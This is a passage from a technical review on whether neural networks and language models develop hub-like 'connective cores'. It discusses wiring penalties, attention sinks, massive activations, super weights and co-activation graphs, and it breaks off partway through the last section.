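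The networks in the last row were the most accurate on all three tasks, although they were not small-world and their hubs mostly linked to poorly connected neurons. Shakiba and colleagues suggest that starting weights based on brain activity lead to more distributed networks rather than to "densely interconnected hub cores". High accuracy on these simple tasks therefore did not require small-world wiring or hubs that link to each other.

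Positive assortativity doesn't prove that a network has a rich club either. It averages over all links, including those between poorly connected neurons, so a network can have high assortativity without a group of densely interconnected hubs. No study of spatially embedded networks appears to report a rich-club coefficient. So far there is evidence of modules and some hubs in these networks, but not of a rich club.

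### Brain-inspired modular training

*Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduced brain-inspired modular training, a method meant to produce networks that people can understand by looking at them. It lays out a layered network on a plane and penalises each weight in proportion to the length of its connection, without a communicability term. It also periodically swaps two neurons in the same layer if this shortens the wiring. Each neuron's weights move with it, so the network still computes the same function. Without swaps, training can get stuck with long connections that already work.

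A network that had to compute two formulas with different inputs split into two separate halves, one for each formula. Another network learned to add numbers modulo 59, which is like adding hours on a 59-hour clock. It developed three parallel modules, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters whose answers the network combines.

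Performance fell more on some tasks than on others. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%, but the error on one formula rose about tenfold. Liu and colleagues also tried the method on a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer, whose task was to infer the slope of a line from a single example. Its predictions were still good with very few connections, though its error more than doubled. They caution that the method might not work on larger models.

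*Growing Brains* (2023) later applied the method to recurrent networks, and *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) used a similar penalty in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards. In the 2025 paper, weighting the penalty by distance helped groups of connected neurons match groups of neurons with similar activity.

Liu and colleagues identify their modules by eye. A small-world index would not help, because simple layered networks contain no triangles. The modules also have little in common with a connective core. A penalty on connection length favors separating independent computations, and many of these test problems consist of such computations.

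### Neurons that learn where to sit

The neurons in Achterberg and Akarca's networks have fixed positions. Mészáros and colleagues point out that if training could move the neurons and distance brought only a penalty, the neurons would probably all drift to the centre of the space. In Mészáros's networks, distance is useful because signals take longer to reach more distant neurons, and these delays help the network recognise patterns that unfold over time. Training adjusts both the weights and the positions.

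Mészáros and colleagues trained networks of 128 spiking neurons on spoken digits, with 20 random starts for each setting. Modularity rose steadily as they strengthened a distance-weighted penalty, but an ordinary L1 penalty produced more clustering. They draw two conclusions about small-world structure, neither very secure: networks trained without a penalty become small-world after their longest connections are pruned, and networks trained with a penalty are not small-world.

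The pruned graphs are weak evidence of what the networks learned. Mészáros and colleagues removed the longest 5% to 30% of the connections and ignored the weights of the rest. If every neuron originally connects to every other, the remaining graph depends only on where the neurons are. Linking any scattered points except the most distant pairs produces more clustering than in a random graph, because two points near a third are often near each other. With at least 70% of the links left, paths are also bound to be about as short as in a random graph. The loss of accuracy is better evidence about learning. Pruning long connections harmed these networks less than networks in which training could set each delay freely, so training had made them rely more on short connections.

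The networks trained with a penalty had shorter paths than their shuffled versions. Mészáros and colleagues count a network as small-world only if its paths are about as long as those in the random comparison, so these networks did not qualify. On Humphries and Gurney's ratio, shorter paths would raise a network's score. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that these networks had split into groups that worked separately. If so, the paths could look short because the calculation left out pairs of nodes with no route between them. Global efficiency would avoid this problem.

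### Language models on a sheet

Several groups have given language models a spatial layout, but with a different kind of pressure. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, trained a model similar to the small GPT-2 with 784 units in each attention and MLP output, arranged on a 28 × 28 grid. They added a spatial loss for each of these grids:

spatial loss = ½ × (1 − correlation between r and 1/d)

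For each pair of units, r is the correlation between their activations and d is the distance between them. The loss is low when nearby units have correlated activations and distant units do not. To save computation, the loss is applied only to small neighbourhoods of each grid during training.

The model trained with a spatial loss developed clusters of units that preferred verbs or nouns, like those brain scans have found in people. Its prediction loss was 3.075, compared with 2.966 without the spatial loss, so its perplexity was about 12% higher.

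Rathi and colleagues describe smoothness as a proxy for short wiring, but the loss doesn't penalise any connection. Units in the same grid don't connect directly to one another. Each grid also has its own random arrangement, so the distance between units in successive layers has no meaning. A signal can travel between any two layers without extra penalty, which removes the pressure that makes small-world wiring useful.

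Two other designs act more directly on a model's weights. *Topoformer* (2025) restricts some connections within attention to nearby units. *TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Murty, 2025) arranges the neurons of each MLP on a sheet and rewards the model when the sheet of incoming weights resembles a blurred copy of itself, so that neighbouring neurons pick up similar information. Models of about 125 million parameters trained this way scored the same or nearly the same as ordinary models on a grammar test. But this method also does not penalise the distance a signal travels.

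The largest example so far is Topo-Omni, a model with three billion parameters that handles text, images and sound. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) made it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni-3B with a smoothness loss on a single sheet that covers all the model's layers. It scored 43.8% on a test that combines the three kinds of input, compared with 43.4% for the original model.

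When AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed the 10% of units in the vision layers that responded most selectively to faces, the model almost completely lost its ability to identify faces but could still recognise bodies, scenes and objects. Such a specific loss is typical of damage to a specialist module, not to a connective core. They also note that their sheet does not model the brain's long-range fibres, which would form a core.

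Standard transformer training has no counterpart to wiring length. The neurons of an MLP have no positions, and swapping two of them along with their weights does not change what the model computes. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, does not depend on which components a weight connects. A penalty on wiring length can produce modules and sometimes small-world structure in small networks, but it gives no reason to expect either in an ordinary language model. If such a model has a connective core, something other than a wiring penalty must have produced it.

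## Attention sinks: tokens that receive most of the attention

Attention creates a different kind of graph, whose nodes are the tokens in a text and whose links change with every text. In most large language models, this graph has an obvious hub because many heads give most of their attention to the first token, even if it only marks the start of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A sink easily meets the first criterion for a connective core, concentration, but a token can receive a large share of attention without much information moving from it to other tokens.

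### Counting the attention a token receives

Each head produces its own graph. If token i gives a share A_ij of its attention to token j, the graph has a link from i to j with that weight. A token's weighted in-degree is the total attention it receives:

in-degree of j = sum of A_ij over all tokens i

Information travels the opposite way along these links, from j to i, so a token with a high in-degree is a possible broadcaster.

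Each token's shares add up to 1, so the in-degrees of five tokens add up to 5. But tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, which favours the first token. If every token spreads its attention evenly, the first token's in-degree is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.28, and the last token's is 0.2. The first token therefore looks like a hub before any training. If each later token gives it a share of 0.7, its in-degree rises to 1 + 4 × 0.7, or 3.8.

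This head start matters less in longer texts. With 1,000 tokens, evenly spread attention gives the first token an in-degree of about 7.5, while a 0.7 share from each token gives it about 700. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) divide the first token's in-degree by the number of tokens and count a head as having a sink if the result is above 0.3. Evenly spread attention would score 0.46 over five tokens, enough to count as a sink, but only 0.07 over the 64 tokens they used. By this measure, 77% of the heads in GPT2-XL and 99% of those in LLaMA3-8B have a sink.

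In language models, some measures of token importance can't separate the effects of training from those of the model's design. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) ranks tokens by how much time a random walk along the attention links spends on each. This ranking is informative in image models, where every token can attend to every other. In a language model, the first token can attend only to itself, so every walk eventually ends up there permanently, and the first token would get the whole score even if the weights were random.

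### How sinks came to light

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across sinks while trying to run models on very long texts. A model normally stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the text. Storing only the most recent keys and values saves memory, but when they did this with Llama-2-13B, keeping 1,024 tokens at a time, its perplexity on a book was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the most recent 1,020 lowered it to 5.40.

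The content of those four tokens hardly mattered, since replacing them with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60. The model needed something in that position to absorb attention. If a head gives 0.7 of its attention to the first token and that token is removed, the other tokens' shares must grow from a total of 0.3 to 1, so each contributes more than three times as much as before.

This damage is general, whereas losing a core is expected to cause selective damage. It also varies between models, and in the same kind of test Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from 12.1 to 17.9. Xiao and colleagues used their finding to build StreamingLLM, a method that always keeps a few initial tokens and ran stably on texts of 4 million tokens. It doesn't extend a model's memory, because the model still loses anything that drops out of the recent window.

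Sinks appear early in training. When Gu and colleagues trained models of about 60 million parameters for 20,000 steps, sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but not when the training data was very limited. Finished models form sinks even without meaningful text. When the input was random tokens, 91% of LLaMA3-8B's heads still had a sink. When the input was one token repeated, no head had a sink, because every position held the same vector and the first no longer stood out.

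### A way for a head to do nothing

A head's attention shares have to add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant. A sink can take that attention with little effect on the head's output. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows this in one head of Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the start marker, whose value vector is the smallest in the example, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

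Gu and colleagues tested this explanation by giving each head an extra key it could attend to, with a value fixed at zero. In the trained model, 73% of heads had a sink on the extra key and none had one on the first token. The model predicted text as well as before. When they instead fixed the extra value at a large size, the sinks moved back to the first token, so heads evidently use a sink because its output is small.

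Barbero and colleagues argue that doing nothing has a further benefit in deep models. Attention averages vectors from different positions, and after many layers of averaging the positions could become too similar to tell apart. When they changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, from "greatest" to "best" for example, the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if they had removed the start marker. Their account predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and they found both:

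- Small models trained on sequences of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, and models trained on longer sequences had many more.
- In the LLaMA 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion.

The Gemma test is less conclusive than it looks, because removing the start marker also gives the model input unlike its training data. When Barbero and colleagues removed the marker from a small model that had always been trained with one, its loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed marker used whatever token came first as its sink, and its loss was 2.70. Sinks also depend on head width, not only on model size. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained models whose standard version has 7 billion parameters,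 and found that sinks rose from 4% to 46% as they widened each head from 8 dimensions to 128. They suggest that a wider head has more room to separate the sink's key from all the others.

### Testing the sink as a hub

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts two views of what a sink is for. A sink could be an empty position that receives unneeded attention, or it could hold information that the model uses later. Only in the second case would it resemble a connective core.

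A head copies each token's value vector, scaled by the share of attention the token receives. Suppose a sink receives 0.7 of the attention and its value vector has size 0.05, while the other tokens share the remaining 0.3 and have value vectors of size 1. The sink then contributes 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 and the other tokens contribute 0.3, so the sink provides about a tenth of the total.

This sum ignores the directions of the vectors, and contributions from different tokens can partly cancel. If thirty tokens share the 0.3 equally and their values point in unrelated directions, the size of their combined contribution is only about 0.055. The sink's 0.035 could then noticeably affect the head's output.

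The first token attends to no other token, so its vectors in every layer depend on that token alone. If every text begins with the same start marker, those vectors are always the same and carry no information about the rest of the text. A head can add more or less of this constant vector at another position, but the variation comes from the token at that position, not from the sink. The first token therefore fails the test of variable content, however many heads attend to it.

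Sinks can also form later in the text, at full stops and line breaks. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the vectors of these later sinks point in almost the same direction as the first token's after an early layer, because the same extreme values in a few channels dominate them all. Heads that attend to these tokens therefore receive little of the information that distinguished them, even though the tokens could in principle summarise the words before them.

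Transformers that read molecules, with atoms as the tokens, can also give the most attention to an atom that is no more important than the others. *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?* (Bismuth, 2026) found that GRIT, a leading model of this kind, rarely formed sinks, but replacing its scoring rule with the dot product that language models use raised its sink rate from 0.09 to 0.68. In models with dot products, removing the sink did about as much harm as removing a random atom, whereas in GRIT the atoms that received the most attention did matter to the predictions.

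### Sinks that carry something

Some sinks in image models send much more to other tokens. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, first trained a small transformer on a broadcasting task, in which it had to find one token and add a transformed copy of it to every position. The model learned to make that token a sink in its first layer, with a value as large as any other token's. Training can therefore produce a sink that works as a real hub when the task requires one.

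Fesser and colleagues then looked for both kinds of sink in DINOv2, a large image model. In early and middle layers, they found sinks whose values were less than a fifth of the usual size, which is consistent with these sinks doing nothing. In deeper layers, they found sinks whose values were of normal size and that added nearly the same vector to every position. Setting those values to zero substantially changed the model's final representations.

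But when Fesser and colleagues replaced a broadcasting sink's value with the value from a different image, the effect was much smaller than when they replaced it with an ordinary token's value. Most of what these sinks broadcast is apparently the same for every image. The sinks therefore meet half of the fourth criterion, because many positions receive the signal, but largely fail the other half.

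*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports a more promising result for language models that also handle sound and video. Adding information to the sink tokens consistently improved performance. Other parts of these models can evidently use information from the sinks, even if the sinks normally carry almost none after training. The study also found that removing the strongest dimension of the sinks' keys made the models worse, but this is not evidence that the sinks carry content, because keys control where attention goes.

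A token designed as a hub may not become one. Many image transformers have a special token for collecting information from the whole picture. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) finds that in the more accurate models, the image patches largely bypass this token and exchange information among themselves.

### Models without sinks

If a sink mainly lets a head do nothing, a model with another way to do this shouldn't need sinks. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added a gate, a learned multiplier between 0 and 1 that can shrink a head's output directly. The table shows results for models with 15 billion parameters.

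| Gate | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One per coordinate of each head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| On each head's output, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

Sinks almost vanished in the two best models, so good performance doesn't require them. But removing the sinks isn't the whole reason for the improvement. A gate that can't fall below 0.5, and so can't switch a head off, left the sinks nearly intact but still produced almost half of the gain in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute this part to the extra nonlinearity that any gate adds.

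Gating showed its clearest advantage on long texts. Up to 32,000 tokens, the length used in training, gated and ordinary models scored about the same on a test of long-context skills. After a standard adjustment that extends the limit to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 at that length and the ordinary one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suggest that sinks adapt poorly when the adjustment changes how heads encode position.

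Changing how heads calculate attention can also remove sinks. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax, the function that makes the shares add up to 1, with separate scores that have no fixed total. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2%, and the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. Softmax may not be the only cause, since *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) measures a similar pull towards the first token in Mamba, a type of model without softmax attention.

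Other designs keep the sink but give it a dedicated token. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model with a learned sink token at the start of every text. The model then needed only that token, instead of several initial ones, to handle long streams. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) does the same for diffusion language models, which fill in text in any order and whose sinks move around. A fixed sink token improved their performance.

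Removing one kind of sink can produce more of the other. When Fesser and colleagues trained image models with gates, the do-nothing sinks disappeared, but the number of broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. Adding a separate pathway for shared information, and penalising attention for carrying it, reduced this to 0.53. Accuracy on ImageNet was about 60% to 61% with or without these changes, but fell to 55% when the pathway and penalty were used without gates. Some shared signal therefore seems useful to these models, whether it travels through attention or the separate pathway. The researchers identified the new sinks by the size of their values and the similarity of their outputs, which doesn't show whether the signal varies from image to image.

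### Small worlds among token states

Sinks make path lengths in attention graphs almost meaningless. If every token has a strong link to the first one, any two tokens are at most two steps apart when direction is ignored. *Do Large Language Models Play Six Degrees of Separation?* (Sayeedi, 2026) avoids this problem by using vector similarity instead of attention, linking two tokens if the cosine similarity between their vectors in a given layer exceeds a threshold.

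Sayeedi tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of 150 to 300 tokens. These are short by current standards, though the paper calls them long contexts. In each passage, a separate model picked two distant words with very different meanings. Sayeedi checked whether a path joined the two words and counted its links, or hops. In the second layer, almost no pairs had a path at any threshold. The table shows the results for a late layer of each model.

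| Threshold | Pairs with a path, Qwen | Pairs with a path, Phi | Average hops, Qwen | Average hops, Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0% | 12.3% | – | 4.93 |
| 0.81 | 7.5% | 42.0% | 4.93 | 3.60 |
| 0.77 | 30.0% | 58.9% | 4.40 | 2.50 |
| 0.75 | 48.5% | 64.2% | 4.34 | 2.16 |

Sayeedi concludes that late layers suddenly become small-world networks, in which any two concepts are within six hops. The data don't support this. The share of connected pairs rises gradually as the threshold falls, and the average path lengths leave out every pair without a path. The paper reports no clustering coefficient, which is half of the definition of a small world, and no comparison with random graphs. Paths of four or five hops are normal in graphs this small. A random graph of 200 nodes with an average of three links per node has paths of about 4.8 hops. Vectors in late layers may also be more alike in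 general, in which case a fixed threshold would create more links there regardless of the text.

The paper's figures also conflict with each other. For the same Qwen layer and the same threshold of 0.81, the first table reports that 7.5% of word pairs have a path, while a second reports 92.4%. The distance between the words doesn't explain the difference, because a third table reports 88.6% for words at least 250 tokens apart.

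Sayeedi also used these paths to detect invented answers. This method scored 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.74 for a method based on perplexity. But the factual answers came from prompts that contained the answer, and the invented ones from prompts that did not. A correct answer could repeat a name from the prompt, and two mentions of the same name are likely to have similar vectors. The method may therefore detect copying rather than any wider structure.

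Even a sound small-world result would be little evidence for or against a core, because these links represent similarity, not the passing of information. *Topology of Reasoning* instead groups hidden states into clusters and traces a model's route through them as it solves mathematics problems. Models trained to reason step by step returned to earlier clusters more often, with about five loops per problem, and their graphs had larger diameters, meaning longer paths between the most distant clusters. Such a graph describes the course of a solution, so a hub in it would be a state that the model keeps revisiting, not a component that connects other components.

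## Massive activations, outlier features and super weights

The tokens that act as attention sinks usually have a few extremely large values in their vectors, always in the same channels. Those channels are another candidate for a core, because every later layer can read them and removing the values severely damages the model's performance. Researchers have described three easily confused kinds of extreme value in language models.

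### Channels, values and parameters

An outlier feature is a channel with large values at many tokens. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) require the values to reach a magnitude of 6 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, they found about 150,000 such values per text of 2,048 tokens, all in the same six channels. They were trying to store models in 8-bit numbers, where a few large values stretch the scale so far that many small ones round to zero.

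*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Mingjie Sun, Xinlei Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a single value at a single token that exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. The largest in LLaMA2-7B was 2,622, compared with a median of 0.2. This model has at most four massive activations per text. They occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, in channels 1415 and 2533, neither of which is an outlier feature.

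A super weight is a single parameter whose removal wrecks the model. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identifies one in Llama-7B, among the output weights of the third layer's MLP. Most of the models examined in the paper have at most three, and none has more than six.

| | Outlier features | Massive activations | Super weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | up to 13 billion parameters | LLaMA2-7B | Llama-7B |
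| Number | at most 7 channels | at most 4 of about 40,000 values | 1 of about 7 billion parameters |
| Effect of setting to zero | perplexity rises by 600–1,000% | average accuracy falls from 69% to 37% | average accuracy falls from 70% to 35% |
| Comparison | 7 random channels: perplexity rises by 0.1% | as many typical values: no loss | 7,000 other large weights: accuracy falls to 69% |

Super weights help produce massive activations. The super weight in LLaMA2-7B writes to channel 2533, one of the two channels where Mingjie Sun and colleagues found massive activations. When Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight in Llama-7B, the massive activation shrank by 75%.

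Newer models also have massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found them in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that in Gemma 3 they can exceed 65,536, roughly the largest number that a common 16-bit format can hold. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are similarly critical.

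### From an early MLP to a sink

The chain that leads to a sink starts in an early MLP. In Llama-type models, each MLP neuron computes two weighted sums of its input h, passes one through a nonlinear function called SiLU, and multiplies the results:

neuron output = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. If both sums are large and positive, doubling the input roughly quadruples the output. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that one or two early layers create the massive activations in this way. The affected channels all respond to nearly the same direction in the input, so they spike together in fixed proportions.

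The first token almost always triggers the spike. It can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same transformation to it in every text, which pushes its vector towards the trigger direction. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. *House of Cards* (2024) describes an exception in Mistral-7B, which has its massive activations at the first full stop when the text has no start marker. Adding the marker moves them to the marker.

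Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the trigger for massive activations to a single input channel, which in LLaMA-3.2-1B is channel 894 of 2,048. In one example, its value at the first token was 8.8, while every other channel stayed below 2. Most of the amplification from this value to outputs of up to about 400 comes from a single neuron. Mao and colleagues dispute Shangwen Sun's assumption that SiLU barely changes the values at these tokens, which they found approximately true in only one of six models. In both accounts, the output grows with the square of the input.

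Later layers add much smaller values to the same channels, so the massive activations stay nearly constant through the middle of the model. But each attention layer first rescales its input, dividing every channel by the root mean square of all of them. Suppose a token's vector has 4,096 channels, with 2,600 and −1,500 in two of them and about 0.2 in the rest. The root mean square is about 47, so the two large values become 55 and −32, and the others shrink to 0.004. The rescaled vector is then almost identical to that of any other token with the same two large values.

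A head computes the token's key from this nearly constant vector, so the key is nearly constant too. In some heads, most tokens' queries match this key better than any other, so the token becomes an attention sink.

Near the end of the model, one or more layers write values of about the same size and opposite sign, which cancel the massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear in the second of 32 layers and disappear in the 31st. In Qwen3 8B, they appear in the seventh of 36 layers and disappear in the last two. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* attributes the sudden drop to a layer's negative eigenvalues, which make the layer's output point the opposite way from part of its input.

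### Which links the experiments support

The evidence for the late cancellation comes from observing what each layer writes, but interventions support the earlier steps. Mao and colleagues gave the early MLP random vectors and swapped each vector's largest value into a chosen channel. Putting it in channel 894 produced massive activations, but putting it in channel 0 or 1742 did not. They confirmed the role of such a channel in six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

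Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested whether massive activations cause attention sinks in LLaMA3 8B by removing only the first layer's MLP output at the first token. That token's vector then remained at most twice as large as the others. The share of heads with a sink at that token, normally between 85% and 100% in the relevant layers, fell to zero.

This step depends on the model. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, held the three largest channels at zero or at their median in every layer. Average attention to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049 in Llama-3-8B, barely changed in GPT-2 (0.547 to 0.550), and rose from 0.640 to 0.713 in Pythia-410m. The loss rose in all three models, from 3.2–3.8 to 8.3–14.1, while clamping random channels added at most 0.18. Losing the attention sink therefore can't explain all of the damage. Li used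 only eight texts, and because only three channels were clamped, smaller spikes might have sustained the sinks in GPT-2 and Pythia.

Training experiments also separate the two phenomena. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
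| Extra rescaling of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function in place of rescaling | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each channel of a head's output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Loss only on tokens after about the first 1,000 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Two of the changes nearly removed the massive activations but left many attention sinks. Another removed most of the sinks, while the largest activation grew tenfold. A model can evidently have either without much of the other and still predict text about as well.

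### Why training produces them

Mingjie Sun and colleagues argue that attention needs a constant term and that models store one in the massive activations. They trained a GPT-2 model in which each head had an extra learned key and value that do not depend on the text. This model had no massive activations and performed as well as the standard one. Adding only a learned sink token did not remove the massive activations.

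*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes a reason the values become so large. During training, many later tokens attend to the sink, so their error signals accumulate there. Rescaling divides each token's signal by the size of its vector, so a huge vector receives only a small correction. When the study added another way to weaken these signals, massive activations shrank but the sinks remained. Sinks may therefore promote massive activations during training, even if massive activations produce the sinks when the finished model runs. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) argues that gates work partly by weakening the same signals.

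Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, limits how large massive activations grow. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) reports that their peak size falls roughly with the square root of the decay setting. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues turned weight decay off, the largest activation reached 12,275.

Chance determines which channels are affected. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed, and no channel was among the three largest in more than one version. Large values may settle in single channels because Adam, the standard optimiser, adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. McClendon and colleagues cite a 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens with a different optimiser, that did not develop the usual outliers. This fits the earlier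 point that rotating the residual stream can remove a hub channel without changing what the model computes.

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, 2026) found massive activations in image classifiers without attention, so attention cannot be the whole explanation. They argue that a large constant keeps neurons away from the point where they switch on or off, so small changes to the input have less effect. Zeroing the four largest activations in a small GPT cut the share of predictions that survived an attack from 59% to 2%, while zeroing four random ones cut it only to 57%. But zeroing the largest four also cut accuracy from 63% to 26%, so the test can't isolate an effect on robustness.

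### Indispensable constants

Massive activations clearly meet the concentration criterion. The channels rise together, but this is weak evidence that they are connected to each other, because the same early MLP writes to all of them. There is also no evidence that they link modules, since later layers can read every channel.

Massive activations fail the test of variable content. Mingjie Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations in two models, at the point where they first appear, with their averages over 100 texts.

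| Model | Perplexity, unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |

The models depend on the values being present but make no measurable use of how they vary. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same constancy in Qwen3-4B, where the first token's vector points in almost the same direction for different inputs. Partly masking that vector before attention raised the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 53.8% to 54.3%, so the constancy may slightly harm performance.

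Removing Llama-7B's super weight also damages much more than the model's ability to combine information from different sources. The intact model continues "Summer is hot. Winter is" with "cold", at a probability of 81%, but after the removal its most likely next word is "the", at 9%.

The replacement test is strong evidence against treating the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B as a carrier of information. That activation varies enough across texts to carry some, with a standard deviation of 141, hundreds of times the size of a typical activation. But the test removed all of that variation without hurting performance. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues point out that the strength of the sinks in the middle layers varies with the prompt, even though the massive activation does not. On their account, the constant activation acts as a switch that lets many heads stop mixing information. That would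 be a form of global control, but as with any first-token sink, the variation comes from the tokens that attend to it.

Super weights may do more than maintain a constant activation. When Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight but restored the massive activation, the model recovered only about 42% of its lost accuracy. The true figure may be lower, because two of the seven restored test scores match the original model's to the last digit, which is odd when perplexity was still above 700. The super weight affects the same channel at every token, so part of its effect could be on signals that vary. However, the weight itself is fixed and can only amplify a neuron's output.

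The evidence for carrying content is strongest for outlier features. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) tested whether a threshold on one channel of a model's output could classify sentences. On a question-answering test, BERT's fifth-largest outlier channel lost only 0.56% compared with the full vector, although the largest lost 22%. Such a channel clearly varies with the input, but a classifier's ability to read information at the end of the model doesn't show that other components use it earlier. Dettmers and colleagues set outlier features to zero, which can't show whether the model needs the information they carry or only a constant value.

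### Why removal does so much damage

The rescaling example shows why removing a constant can do so much damage. With the two massive values in place, an ordinary value of 0.2 enters the next layer as 0.004. If both are set to zero, the root mean square drops from 47 to 0.2 and the same value enters as 1, more than 200 times larger. Later layers then receive a vector unlike any they received in training. The damage shows that these layers had adapted to the constant, but not that the constant was bringing information together.

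A weight's size is also a poor guide to its importance. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) reproduced the collapse in five models using the locations that Yu and colleagues had published. In five other models, removing weights chosen only for their large size had no measurable effect.

Removing super weights damages a model, but training only those weights can damage it too. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B, which they treated as super weights, its accuracy on science questions fell from 61% to 26%, about what guessing would give. Training the same number of random weights in the MLP output matrices instead raised accuracy from 61% to 64%.

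A better removal test for a connective core would replace a component's output with its average instead of zero, then look for selective damage. If the component only supplies a constant, as the massive activations do, this replacement would do no harm.

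## Hub neurons in co-activation graphs of language models

Neuroscientists who scan living brains often build graphs from activity instead of fibres. They record a signal from each region, correlate every pair of signals, and link the regions whose activity rises and falls together, which gives a graph of functional connectivity. Several research groups have applied this method to language models, treating successive tokens as moments in time. One group found hubs that stay the same from text to text, and removing a few of them severely impairs the model. These hubs could form a connective core, or massive activations, the huge values in a few fixed channels, could produce much the same findings.

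### From moments to tokens

A program runs the model on a text of n tokens and records each unit's activation at each token, so that every unit has a list of n numbers. The correlation between two units x and y is

r = average of (x − mean of x)(y − mean of y) / (standard deviation of x × standard deviation of y)

The correlation between two neurons' activations is 1 if they always rise and fall together in proportion, −1 if one always falls in proportion as the other rises, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The program either keeps all the correlations as weights or keeps only the strongest as links, then calculates the usual graph measures.

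As with correlated attention heads, a link in this graph does not show that anything passes between two units. Most of these graphs cover one layer at a time, and units in the same layer can't send anything to one another. A group of densely linked hubs in such a graph is a group of units with similar activity, and Shanahan's definition requires much more than that.

### Predicting perplexity from a graph

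The best-known study of this kind is *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* by Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025). The nodes in their graphs, which they call neurons, are the channels of the residual stream in one layer, so each graph of the small GPT-2 has 768 nodes. They built one graph for each of about 10,000 texts of 256 to 1,024 tokens. Then they trained a probe, a small separate model, to predict the language model's perplexity on each text from the graph alone. They gave a second probe the channels' activations instead.

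The table shows R², the share of the variation in perplexity that the better probe of each kind explained on new texts.

| Model | From activations | From the graph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.91 |

Predictions from the graph still had an R² above 0.6 when Zheng and colleagues kept only the strongest 1% of its links. Graphs from the middle layers gave the best predictions.

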